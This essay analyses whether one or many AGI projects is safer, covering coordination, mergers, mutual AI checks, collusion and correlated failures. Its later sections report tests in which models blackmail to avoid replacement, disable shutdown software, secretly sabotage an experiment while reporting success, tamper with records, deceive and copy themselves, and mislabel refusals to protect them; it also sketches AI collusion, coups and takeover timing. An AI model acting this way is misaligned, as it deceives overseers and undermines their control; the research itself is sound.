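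How much risk of war a leader should accept depends on what would happen otherwise. Suppose the first AGI is safe and nine other projects are close behind, each with a 5% chance of producing an unsafe system. If any unsafe system would be fatal, leaving the nine alone carries a 37% risk of catastrophe. An attempt certain to stop them would reduce the total risk, even if it had a 25% chance of starting a catastrophic war. If defences would stop 90% of unsafe systems, leaving the projects alone carries a risk of only about 4%, and the same attempt would be reckless.

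The leader may not weigh these odds cautiously. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to seize control of the world, but Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes Bostrom's view that much of what keeps humans from exploiting such an advantage would not restrain an AI. For example, people are reluctant to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI without this reluctance might gamble. A sovereign AI is therefore riskier in this respect than an AI-empowered project, in which people still make the decision.

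Obedience could also prevent a safe AI from stopping a dangerous project, even if it knew exactly how. A responsible company would tell its AI to obey the law, and an AI with the safety property would do so. Breaking into a competitor's computers to delete a half-trained model is a crime in most countries, but an unsafe AI could ignore such laws. Goertzel's Nanny has a similar problem because it is not allowed to act against a strong majority of people. Turchin and colleagues add that publicly advising the first developers to program an AI for world takeover might itself have legal consequences.

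The usual answer is that governments can authorise what companies can't. States already carry out sabotage abroad, as with Stuxnet, the computer virus that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Christiano thought that an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's without serious repercussions, so a state might take control of the leading project. But one country's authorisation does not bind the others, and it brings back the danger of war. A leader could avoid both problems only by getting the other powers to agree to the restrictions.

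### Several leaders acting together

In the mildest version of the argument, a few developers with safe systems, together with their governments, would use law, markets and control of chips, rather than conquest, to keep unsafe projects from getting far. None of them would need a decisive advantage of its own if their combined power were enough.

Bostrom describes how such a group could grow. If a code of conduct requires its followers to favor one another, outsiders have a selfish reason to join once enough people have adopted the code and can monitor and enforce it well enough. Among AI developers, the code might require members to rent out computing power and share their best models only with developers that accept safety inspections. A newcomer that refused would have to find its own chips and compete without the members' best models. If every developer eventually joined and the code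 covered enough of what they did, Bostrom would count the result as a kind of singleton.

Chips are an obvious point of control because few factories make them. Turchin and colleagues counted around 200 worldwide, each costing billions of dollars, but warned that enough computers might already exist to build AGI, in which case controls on new chips would come too late. Such controls would also weaken if better methods let people train dangerous systems on ordinary machines.

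*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities while preserving access to current, safe applications. The treaty would bind every competing developer, stopping the safe leaders as well as the unsafe followers, so it doesn't depend on a safe developer winning.

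In 2019, Turchin and colleagues argued that an international agency for AI would have to act faster and more forcefully than the one that inspects nuclear sites, and would amount to a world government for AI. They expected countries to give it little or no support without a spectacular accident. Support for milder forms of coordination has since grown. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The institute's own recommendations include joint US–Chinese guidelines for managing the risks of rapid progress, and preparations for verifying that each side keeps to an agreement.

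Some people want to combine coordination with a lead. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* advises the United States to extend its lead over China to gain both time to manage the risks and leverage in negotiations. Whether cooperation or a lead works better may depend on facts nobody knows yet. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* finds that cooperative development does best if AGI is further away and fairly easy to make safe. A strategy based on one side's advantage becomes more viable if AGI is near or safety is moderately difficult, particularly when cooperation looks unlikely.

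### Merging the projects

Developers could also reduce the number of projects by merging. If ten projects with a 5% chance of failure each became one project with the same chance, the risk of an unsafe system would fall from 40% to 5%. If only six of the ten merged, five projects would remain and the risk would be 23%.

Proposals differ mainly in who would take part. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a national programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Turchin and colleagues discuss an international alternative, an "AI CERN" named after the European particle physics laboratory, which would build a limited AI to help prevent dangerous ones. They feared that it might already be too late, because many large companies had their own projects and much hardware and published research was available.

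The American Baruch Plan of 1946 was an attempt to pool nuclear research. According to Dialogue Review, it collapsed when Stalin recognised that America's allies could easily outvote the Soviet Union. A joint AGI project would face the same question of control, since a country that expects to lose every vote has little reason to give up its own project.

Hadshar, Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, examined a more limited merger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They thought it would end the race among Western developers but might intensify the race with China, and they were unsure whether it would make the models harder to steal. They were more confident that it would concentrate power, which was their main reason for tentatively concluding that the merger would be a bad idea.

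Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar develop this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and they can refuse. A leader whose AI systems carried out the orders instead would not need their consent. Someone could also train systems to be secretly loyal to one person, or keep the most capable systems for a small group. All of this is easier with only one project, because no rival has a comparable system to expose or resist the plot. As in Herd's scenario, an AI's obedience to its operators is no protection.

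The best reply to the worry that one project means one ruler is that several governments could share control of it, each with its own inspectors and the power to block a release. Bostrom also argues that a singleton created in advance could distribute the benefits more fairly than one that emerges when some group makes a breakthrough and uses it against everyone else. If somebody will gain overwhelming power anyway, it seems better to agree on the rules beforehand. But the rules have to stay in force after the AI exists, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that people may prevent misuse for a while and then fail as institutions and their leaders change.

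Merging also removes some chances to recover from mistakes. Bostrom writes that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad, because "all the eggs are in one basket". When a country adopts a ruinous policy today, its people can emigrate, other countries can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can copy more successful countries. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and surveillance might make it permanent. *How to Make the Future Better* similarly recommends delaying events that could force civilisation onto one trajectory.

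For accidents, at least, this loss can be compared with the gain from having fewer projects. With ten projects, the chance of catastrophe is roughly ten times the chance that a given project produces an unsafe system that nobody can stop. Merging them into one therefore lowers the risk unless it makes an unsafe system about ten times more likely to escape control. It can't do that if an unsafe system would already overcome a ten-project world's defences more than about one time in ten, so in that case a single project is safer. If those defences fail only one time in a hundred, and each project has a 5% chance of producing an unsafe system, the ten projects carry a combined risk of about 0.5%, while a single project with nobody outside to stop its mistakes could carry a risk of up to 5%.

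## The case that many competing systems keep each other in check

The case for keeping projects separate therefore depends on how reliably a world with many projects can stop an unsafe system. People who favour many projects expect other AI systems to provide most of that defence. If many systems have similar power, no single one is stronger than all the others combined. Systems from different makers can monitor one another, and each maker gains by exposing a rival's faults. A mistake in one system's goals stays in that system unless other makers repeat it.

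If this is right, having more projects can help. Suppose ten equally powerful systems each have an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, and any majority can restrain the rest. The chance that at least one is unsafe is 40%, but the chance that unsafe systems form a majority is about three in a million. If each system has a 30% chance of being unsafe, the chance of an unsafe majority is 5% with ten systems and 0.1% with fifty. Under these assumptions, more projects make the world safer, even though they make it almost certain that some system is unsafe.

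The effect reverses if a typical system is more likely than not to be unsafe. If each system has a 60% chance of being unsafe, the chance of an unsafe majority rises from 63% with ten systems to 90% with fifty. The calculation also fails if many makers share the same flaw, if one system is far stronger than the others, or if attacking is so much easier than defending that a majority can't restrain a minority.

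### The net of AIs

Turchin and colleagues compare their net of AIs to an immune system, which keeps a single cancerous cell from growing without limit. The net as a whole is much more intelligent than any rogue member, so it can act as a police force. Its members are open enough to one another to notice when one of them starts to grow. Because they have different goals, a mistake in specifying one system's goals is also less likely to wipe out everything people value. The conditions are:

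- Many superhuman AIs exist.
- All of them benefit from cooperating, and they have a peaceful way to settle conflicts.
- Their final goals differ, and some of those goals are better for people than others.
- They can expand into space in different directions, which gives even very ambitious AIs less to fight over.
- They find it worthwhile to create an AI police force that stops dangerous systems from developing.

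Turchin and colleagues call the result a "Multipolar Singleton", because constant trade and negotiation would coordinate the world much as a single ruling agency would. They are unsure whether it would be stable, since it might collapse into war or shrink to one dictatorial AI. Some members might also have goals that harm people.

Having many projects helps produce many AIs with different goals, but it doesn't give those AIs a peaceful way to settle conflicts. A police force that AIs set up for their own benefit would protect people only if the AIs had some reason to include them.

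The number of AIs would depend partly on how fast they improve, since slow improvement gives more projects time to catch up. Turchin and colleagues expect two dominant AIs to reach a semi-stable standoff like the Cold War, and a few dozen to behave more like nation states. If there were thousands or billions of AIs, none far above human level, their relations might resemble those between people.

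Speed also determines whether the other systems can react in time. Suppose one of ten equal systems starts doubling its capability every month, while the others take six months to double. It overtakes the other nine combined in just under four months. Before then, the others have to detect the change, agree on a response and carry it out.

AI developers could prepare for this by forming what Turchin and colleagues call an open net of teams, which share their ideas, data and results. No member could easily get far ahead, and outsiders would lack the shared knowledge. Secrecy would be a warning sign, as when German scientists stopped publishing papers about uranium in 1939. But some teams might use the shared results without contributing, and Bostrom objects that openness could speed up dangerous research. Turchin and colleagues add that a dangerous AI might kill everyone quickly through a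 local action, such as making a virus, but they argue that many AIs could probably watch one another closely enough to prevent such an act or contain its results.

### OpenAI, LeCun and Buterin

OpenAI's founders held a version of this view. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman proposed to Elon Musk in June 2015 that they create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He described this as the distributed version of the future that seemed the safest. The plan still required one project to build the system first, before distributing it.

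That December, OpenAI (2015) said that AI should be an extension of individual human wills, and as widely and evenly distributed as possible. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the original wording, "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website no longer includes "safely".

The journalist Steven Levy asked Altman and Musk whether this would also empower a villain. Altman replied that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones. He expected many AIs to hold back the few people who misused theirs in the same way, and he thought this more likely than a single AI vastly outmatching everything else.

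Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, responded with a story set in the 1920s. A group of wealthy people fears that one country will monopolise uranium and rule the world with atomic bombs. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and send the instructions to every household. But a bomb built slightly wrong blows up half the planet, and within a week people in both hemispheres have made that mistake.

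Alexander accepted that wide distribution makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control. If AI goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human level within weeks, there may never be a time when many similar systems can balance one another. And if nobody can control a powerful AI, it doesn't matter whether its owner is good.

Yann LeCun expressed more confidence when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In an interview published by the journalist Billy Perrigo, he said that if someone programmed an AI to dominate, it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and smarter, good systems would take down the bad ones, as police and armies do. He didn't expect AI to want power unless somebody built that goal into it, and pointed out that orangutans, which are not social animals, have no drive to dominate. In an interview with TIME in January 2024, he dismissed the idea that AI threatens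 humanity's existence. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that people are fundamentally good and that many pessimists about AI doubt this.

Even if most people are good, the most capable system may belong to someone who isn't. LeCun's argument requires the good systems to be smarter than the bad ones, or at least strong enough together to defeat them. His comparison to police and armies is also awkward, because they work best where a state has a near-monopoly on force, which is closer to a singleton than to a balance among equals.

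Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has been more cautious. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he considered encouraging many companies to build AIs so that none would get far ahead. He found the idea interesting but worried that the balance would be unstable, partly because he had seen how hard it was to keep Ethereum decentralised. He preferred to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as better computer security and protection against pandemics. In early 2025 he suggested that governments should also be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency. Later that year he criticised the scenario *AI 2027* for letting the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences hardly improved.

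### Whether the systems would collude

Advanced AIs might cooperate with one another against people. If twenty systems are all much more intelligent than humans, and each gains more from working with the others than from fighting them, their makers can't count on them to fight. Even systems with different goals could cooperate. Suppose one system's goal is to cover the land with solar panels and another's is to cover it with laboratories. They could agree to remove the people who might switch them both off, then divide the land. Two systems would have no reason to bargain only if every gain for one were an equal loss for the other, which is rare.

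Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks designers can prevent such collusion. He made the argument in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, published it again in 2022, and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| Condition | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
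| Effect of one defector | The plot can still succeed | The plot fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Communication | Free | Restricted to a few channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, with little to observe |
| Knowledge of the situation | Everyone has it and knows that the others do | The systems don't share it |

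In Drexler's "agency architecture", several AIs compete to propose plans and others look for faults in them. People choose a plan with advice from AIs. Specialised systems then carry it out in small steps while others monitor the budget and report to people. If one system proposes a vaccine factory that could secretly make a weapon, the deception works only if every critic able to spot the danger stays silent.

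If each system independently has a 90% chance of joining a plot, the chance that all of them join is 35% for ten systems and 0.5% for fifty. Adding systems reduces the risk in this way only if one refusal is enough to ruin the plot. If ten systems out of fifty could succeed without the others, having more systems would give a plotter more potential allies. Copies of one model may also make the same choice, in which case fifty copies are hardly safer than one. Drexler proposes addressing this by using systems with different histories and roles.

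Some experimental evidence suggests that AI systems can learn to collude without instructions. In a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, simple pricing programs in a simulated market learned to keep prices high without communicating. Two programs captured about 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made, compared with 64% for three and 56% for four. Adding competitors weakened the collusion but didn't end it. These programs used the same learning method and repeatedly saw one another's prices, so the experiment is weak evidence about systems kept apart in the way Drexler recommends.

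Drexler's argument is hard to apply to rival AGI projects, mainly because nobody designs the whole arrangement. A company can restrict communication among the systems it runs, but it can't stop its rivals' systems from contacting one another over the internet. Competition supplies many systems and some variety, but most of the other safeguards need someone with authority over all the systems. Drexler has shown how one careful organisation might use several untrustworthy systems safely, which is valuable, but this doesn't show that competing AGIs would restrain one another without supervision.

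However, cooperation between systems need not be bad for people. If some AIs are at least partly safe, they can form an alliance that includes people. Their flaws may also cancel out. If one system would forbid people to take any risks and another would push them into constant adventure, a compromise might leave people free to choose, because both want people to survive. This argument only works if the partly safe systems are powerful enough to affect the bargain, and people would still depend on a negotiation they might not understand.

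### Attacking before a rival arrives

Competition might also make an unsafe system attack too early. It could gain by waiting while it collects money, knowledge and control over machines. But the longer it waits, the more rivals appear, and some of them may try to destroy it. A new version of the same system could also be a rival if its developer has changed its goals.

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of overcoming human defences today. If it succeeds, it must then defeat every other unsafe system, and all the contenders, including it, are equally likely to win. At first it has no rivals. If each year its chance against people doubles and the number of contenders grows by half, it does better to wait. After six years, it has a 64% chance against people and there are about eleven contenders, so its overall chance of ending up in control is 5.6%. If those growth rates are swapped, its overall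 chance falls from 1% to 0.2% after five years, so it does best to attack immediately, even with a 99% chance of failure.

The systems with the most reason to attack early are therefore weak ones that improve slowly, and people have a good chance of defeating them. If there were many unsafe systems, a series of attacks could fail long before any system was strong enough to win, and each failure would be a warning. Rival systems might also help people stop whichever system was closest to winning, or try to gain people's trust by reporting one another's plots.

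The warnings help only if people act on them. If people change nothing and the attempts continue, one will probably succeed eventually, even if each has only a 1% chance. Failed attempts could still kill many people. A cunning system might also provoke a rival into a limited attack to frighten governments into restricting AI development, which would keep new competitors from appearing.

The argument relies on a fairly slow contest between systems with ambitious and incompatible goals. Later rivals could do little to check a system that can overpower everyone within weeks of its creation. Systems with modest goals could share resources instead of competing, and more ambitious systems might still strike a bargain.

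An unsafe system that can make reliable bargains with its rivals has less reason to attack early, but it can also collude with them more easily. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that war is so destructive that there is usually some settlement both sides would prefer. The two sides may fail to reach it because they hide information or can't trust each other to keep their promises. AIs that could inspect one another's code and prove facts about their own goals might overcome both problems. At present, nobody can reliably read a system's goals from its parameters. Systems much better than people at AI research might learn how, and could then bargain instead of attacking, so failed attacks are more likely to come from early, weaker systems.

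### Harm from systems that are each safe

Even if every developer built AGI that stayed within its operators' limits, people could still be in danger. Drexler points out that whoever deploys these systems might be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious, so he thinks lasting safety needs both well-behaved AI and stable defences. Systems that each serve their owners can also together produce an outcome that nobody chose, even if no one behaves badly.

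Andrew Critch and David Krueger described this problem in 2020 in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES). They distinguish situations by how many people give instructions and how many AI systems carry them out. The simplest case is making one system do what one person wants. They argue that situations with many people and many systems need separate research, because success in the simplest case doesn't guarantee a good result when many systems interact.

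Critch gave several examples in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* in 2021. In the "production web", events go roughly like this:

1. Companies buy AI assistants that recommend business decisions. The assistants work so well that managers let them run departments and eventually whole companies.
2. Automated companies negotiate and deliver faster, so companies that keep people in charge lose business to them.
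3. Automated companies in construction, energy, materials and manufacturing trade more and more with one another. Eventually they can keep producing without any help from companies run by people.
4. Life seems good at first. Goods are plentiful, and the workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages.
5. People realise that the companies are no longer working towards anything that serves humanity in the long run. By then, they depend on those companies for basic needs and can't shut them down.
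6. The companies keep expanding and gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

No company has to aim for this result. If automated companies start with 5% of the economy and grow by 20% a year, while the rest grows by 2%, they make up half the economy after about eighteen years. An owner who refuses to automate loses customers to one who automates. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" because it continues no matter which company takes each step.

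A warning from an AI assistant is useful only if its owner can act on it. This weakens the objection that a system that truly served its owner would warn him and refuse to help destroy the air he breathes, so the assistants in this story are not safe. A fishing crew may know that the fish are disappearing and keep fishing anyway, because the other boats will catch whatever it leaves. But AI assistants could also help owners negotiate a common limit, so for the story to come true, people would have to keep failing to cooperate for years despite excellent advice. That makes the last step harder to believe than the early ones. People could still lose control of their economy permanently without dying out.

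Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry to governments and culture in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, for example, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. These losses of human influence can also reinforce one another, as when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law. Turchin and colleagues mention a similar idea of Alexander's, an "ascending economy" whose market agents sacrifice human values for growth.

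Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in their 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide failures among AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination can happen even when the systems have the same goal. For example, two self-driving cars might block an ambulance because they follow different rules for making way for it. Conflict could arise if rival armies used systems that responded to each other's moves within seconds, leaving commanders no time to prevent escalation. A developer that tests its system only in isolation could miss all these dangers, and the more systems there are, the more ways they can interact.

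Financial markets had a small accident of this kind on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of their losses. Regulators found that one large automated sale had set off rapid trading among other firms' programs. In the market where the sale took place, the fall stopped after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. The exchange could impose that pause because every program traded through it. Competing AGI projects have no equivalent, so they may need a common rule even if each builds a safe system.

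## Whether projects succeed and fail together

The argument from numbers and the argument for mutual checks both depend on projects failing independently. If they do, at least one system will probably be unsafe, but probably not most of them. If projects share flaws instead, an unsafe system is less likely to appear, but if one does, the others are more likely to be unsafe too.

Suppose ten projects each have a 20% chance of producing an unsafe system. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one unsafe system is 89% (1 − 0.8^10), and the chance that all ten are unsafe is about one in ten million. Suppose instead that all ten use the same training method, and the only risk is a 20% chance that the method has a flaw that makes every system trained with it unsafe. Then the systems are either all safe or all unsafe, so the chance of at least one unsafe system and the chance that all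 ten are unsafe are both 20%.

Real projects fall somewhere between independent and fully linked. A standard way to model this is the beta-binomial distribution, which treats the failure rate as unknown but the same for all projects, and describes the uncertainty about it with two positive numbers, α and β. The average failure rate is α/(α + β), and the correlation between any two projects is 1/(α + β + 1), where 0 means independent and 1 means fully linked. Setting α = 0.2 and β = 0.8 gives an average of 20% and a correlation of 0.5. The shared rate is then most likely to be close to 0 or 1, as it would be if nearly everything depended on whether the standard method works.

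The first project has a 20% chance of being unsafe. If it is unsafe, the chance for the second rises to 60%, because the failure suggests a problem with the shared method. If it is safe, the chance for the second falls to 10%. If k of the first n projects are unsafe, the next is unsafe with probability (α + k)/(α + β + n). The chance that all ten are safe is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.93 × … × 0.98, or 54%, which leaves a 46% chance of at least one unsafe system. The chance that all ten are unsafe is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.73 × … × 0.92, or 3.4%.

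| Correlation | At least one unsafe | Six or more unsafe | All ten unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 0.6% | 0.00001% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 4% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 16% | 3.4% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 19% | 12% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In every row, an average of two of the ten systems are unsafe. Correlation raises both the chance that every system is safe and the chance that no safe system exists to contain the unsafe ones. If a single unsafe system would be fatal, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 almost halves the risk. If safe systems could contain the unsafe ones whenever at least half of all systems were safe, the same change raises the risk from 0.6% to 16%. Whether correlation reduces the risk therefore depends on how well safe systems could contain unsafe ones.

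Correlation also makes the number of projects less important. At a correlation of 0.5, going from ten projects to the 72 in the 2020 survey raises the chance of at least one unsafe system from 46% to 64%. If the 72 projects were independent, at least one unsafe system would be practically certain.

### What links projects and what separates them

Several things make projects more likely to fail or succeed together:

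- They use similar architectures and training methods.
- They can copy one another's outputs. The United States accuses China of extracting capabilities from American models, which China denies, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).
- Staff move between them. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's safety team before he became chief executive of Anthropic, a rival developer.
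- They read the same published research on safety and can use the same free testing tools.
- They hire the same contractors.
- Some of the same laws apply to them.

Reward hacking is a good example of a flaw that comes from a shared training method. Developers train models by rewarding them for high scores on tasks, and a model may score well without doing the task. In 2016, an OpenAI program learning to play a boat-racing game beat human scores by circling a lagoon and hitting the same three targets, without ever finishing the race. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese and American models all have this problem. A team at the Chinese company Alibaba concluded in June 2026 that reward hacking is an inevitable result of training a model hard towards an imperfect objective. If that is right, a project can't remove the flaw by hiring different staff or writing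 a different mission statement.

Other differences make projects less likely to succeed or fail together, above all their owners' aims, how much they spend on safety and how willing they are to release a risky model. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Z.ai, a Beijing company, delayed its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks for extra safety tests, then released it as an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter.

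Shared training methods probably affect accidents more than choices. Two developers that train their models in the same way may both create a model that cheats, but only one of them may notice and hold it back. And if an owner wants a system that will attack other countries, a safe method shared by every other developer won't prevent that. Using a single correlation for all kinds of failure is therefore a simplification, since accidental flaws may be strongly correlated across projects while deliberate misuse is nearly independent.

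### What safety costs

A safe method can make projects succeed together only if they all adopt it. Whether they do depends largely on the *alignment tax*, the time, money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. In Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano calls a system efficient if it is as cheap and effective as any other that people could build for the same task. If a system can be both efficient and safe, developers have little to gain from an unsafe one, so the safe method would spread without much coordination.

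Christiano thinks there is a good chance that society could handle a 10% gap in efficiency between safe and unsafe systems. For example, he expects researchers to prefer projects they believe benefit humanity, which would slightly hinder unsafe projects. He doubts that society could handle a tenfold gap. He estimates that the relative influence of resources invested in unsafe systems would then grow by a factor of 30 to 1,000 each decade. Even at the low end, unsafe systems that started with 1% of the world's resources would have nearly a quarter of them ten years later.

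He concluded that raising safe systems from 10% to 90% of the efficiency of unsafe ones is more valuable than raising them from 1% to 10%. The exception is a fast takeoff, where a leader with no close rival could use a very inefficient method and still stay ahead. He thought this unlikely.

Suppose ten projects each have an independent 20% chance of building an unsafe system, and a new method cuts that chance to 2%. If all ten use it, the chance of at least one unsafe system falls from 89% to 18%. If the method is expensive and only three use it, the chance is still 80%. If nine use it and one does not, the chance is 33%, and the holdout accounts for almost half of that risk. Under the weakest-link rule, even a small cost of adopting a safety method can therefore matter a lot, because it may deter some projects from using it.

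Even if a safety method were easy to adopt, not everyone would use it. Christiano mentions people who might prefer an unsafe system because they share its goals, or because somebody pays them to use it. And if every project did adopt the same method, they would all share any undiscovered flaw in it.

### The same tests on different developers' models

Nobody has built an AGI, so researchers can't yet measure how strongly the outcomes of AGI projects are correlated. But they can run the same tests on current models from different developers and see whether the models misbehave in the same ways.

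In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models in simulated workplaces where a model could avoid replacement, or achieve its goal, only by harming its employer. The programmer Simon Willison, quoting the results, reports that models from every developer harmed the employer in at least some cases. In a blackmail scenario, the rates were 96% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 95% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for both OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. This looks like a strongly correlated failure across five companies in two countries. But Fortune (2025) notes that the experiments deliberately left the models few options, so the rates are weak evidence of how often any of them would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

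A later study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), found much larger differences when it tested models from six developers. It used Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor plays out a simulated situation with the model under test, and ran two of its scenarios 20 times per model. In one, a model at a fictional AI laboratory had to run an experiment despite its earlier objections. In the other, a company founder asked the model for help with his accounts, which contained a suspicious payment to himself.

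In a separate experiment, the researchers asked models to label transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction. They told each model that marking the refusal as non-compliance, the correct label, would help train future models not to refuse. They made 90 such requests to each model and counted how often it gave the wrong label.

| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Interfered without permission, but said so | Tampered with the founder's records | Gave the wrong label |
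|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 14% |

Models from all five developers interfered openly, but only one Google model repeatedly committed sabotage in secret. For example, Gemini replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. Most models outside the Claude family commonly tampered with records, while the five Claude models that took the labelling test gave the wrong answer between 62% and 86% of the time. Two models from the same developer may therefore be much more alike than two from different developers.

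We can't use these numbers to rank the developers. Lynch and colleagues were looking for striking failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models as they went, so a low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version that would have made a model misbehave. The labelling test used refusals that Claude models were especially likely to defend. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs mentioned that it might be in a test, which may have affected the results. With only 20 runs, a model that never misbehaved could still have a true rate of about 16%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

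The two studies also used different scenarios, so they don't show that failures have become less correlated since 2025. There are signs, though, that different developers can reduce the same failure. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations by Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in blackmail scenarios. After a warning of imminent shutdown, the model still disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

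Other tests suggest that Chinese and American models share many faults. Reuters' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme, just like their US rivals* reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents using Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or challenged the limits on them. In one, agents competed for contracts in a simulated market after learning what their own product could do. Agents using Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Kimi-K2 each made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, and those using DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84%. Deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points after the agents learned from earlier rounds, and American models produced similar results. Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet, but a Chinese company might not report such an escape publicly.

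### Whether models make the same mistakes

Studies of ordinary errors use far more data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on a second set of 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

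Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If this continues, the projects closest to AGI may be the most strongly correlated.

Kim and colleagues also simulated many firms using different language models to screen job applicants, with each firm interviewing the top quarter. If 20 firms had chosen independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared error may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the judgments of 20 different models can be worth much less than 20 independent ones.

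*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 predictions. The usual range for people is 0.1 to 0.3. Leaving out questions whose answers might have appeared in the training data hardly changed the result.

It would be wrong to use 0.77 as the correlation between AGI projects in the beta-binomial model, because a mistaken forecast is very different from an attempt to escape human control, and two models can share gaps in their knowledge without sharing a dangerous goal. These studies are more relevant to whether AI systems could check one another. Kim and colleagues found that models tended to overrate less accurate models when grading them, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. An AI guarding against another company's AI could miss a danger for the same reason. Safety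 tests have this weakness too. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to grade the runs of their sabotage and fraud scenarios, so any blind spot in GPT-5.5 could affect the results for every developer.

### Differences in safeguards

Developers differ more clearly in the safeguards they add against misuse. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, has tested several Chinese models. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

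CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that were openly about hacking, but it never refused to develop working attacks on software when the request did not sound malicious. It answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models and less often than other Chinese ones. No publicly known hijacking attack succeeded against it. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the British government's AI Security Institute, Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. So Chinese developers share some weaknesses but still differ considerably.

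When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary said they showed that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and cites an independent index showing a steadier capability gap than CAISI's measurements do.

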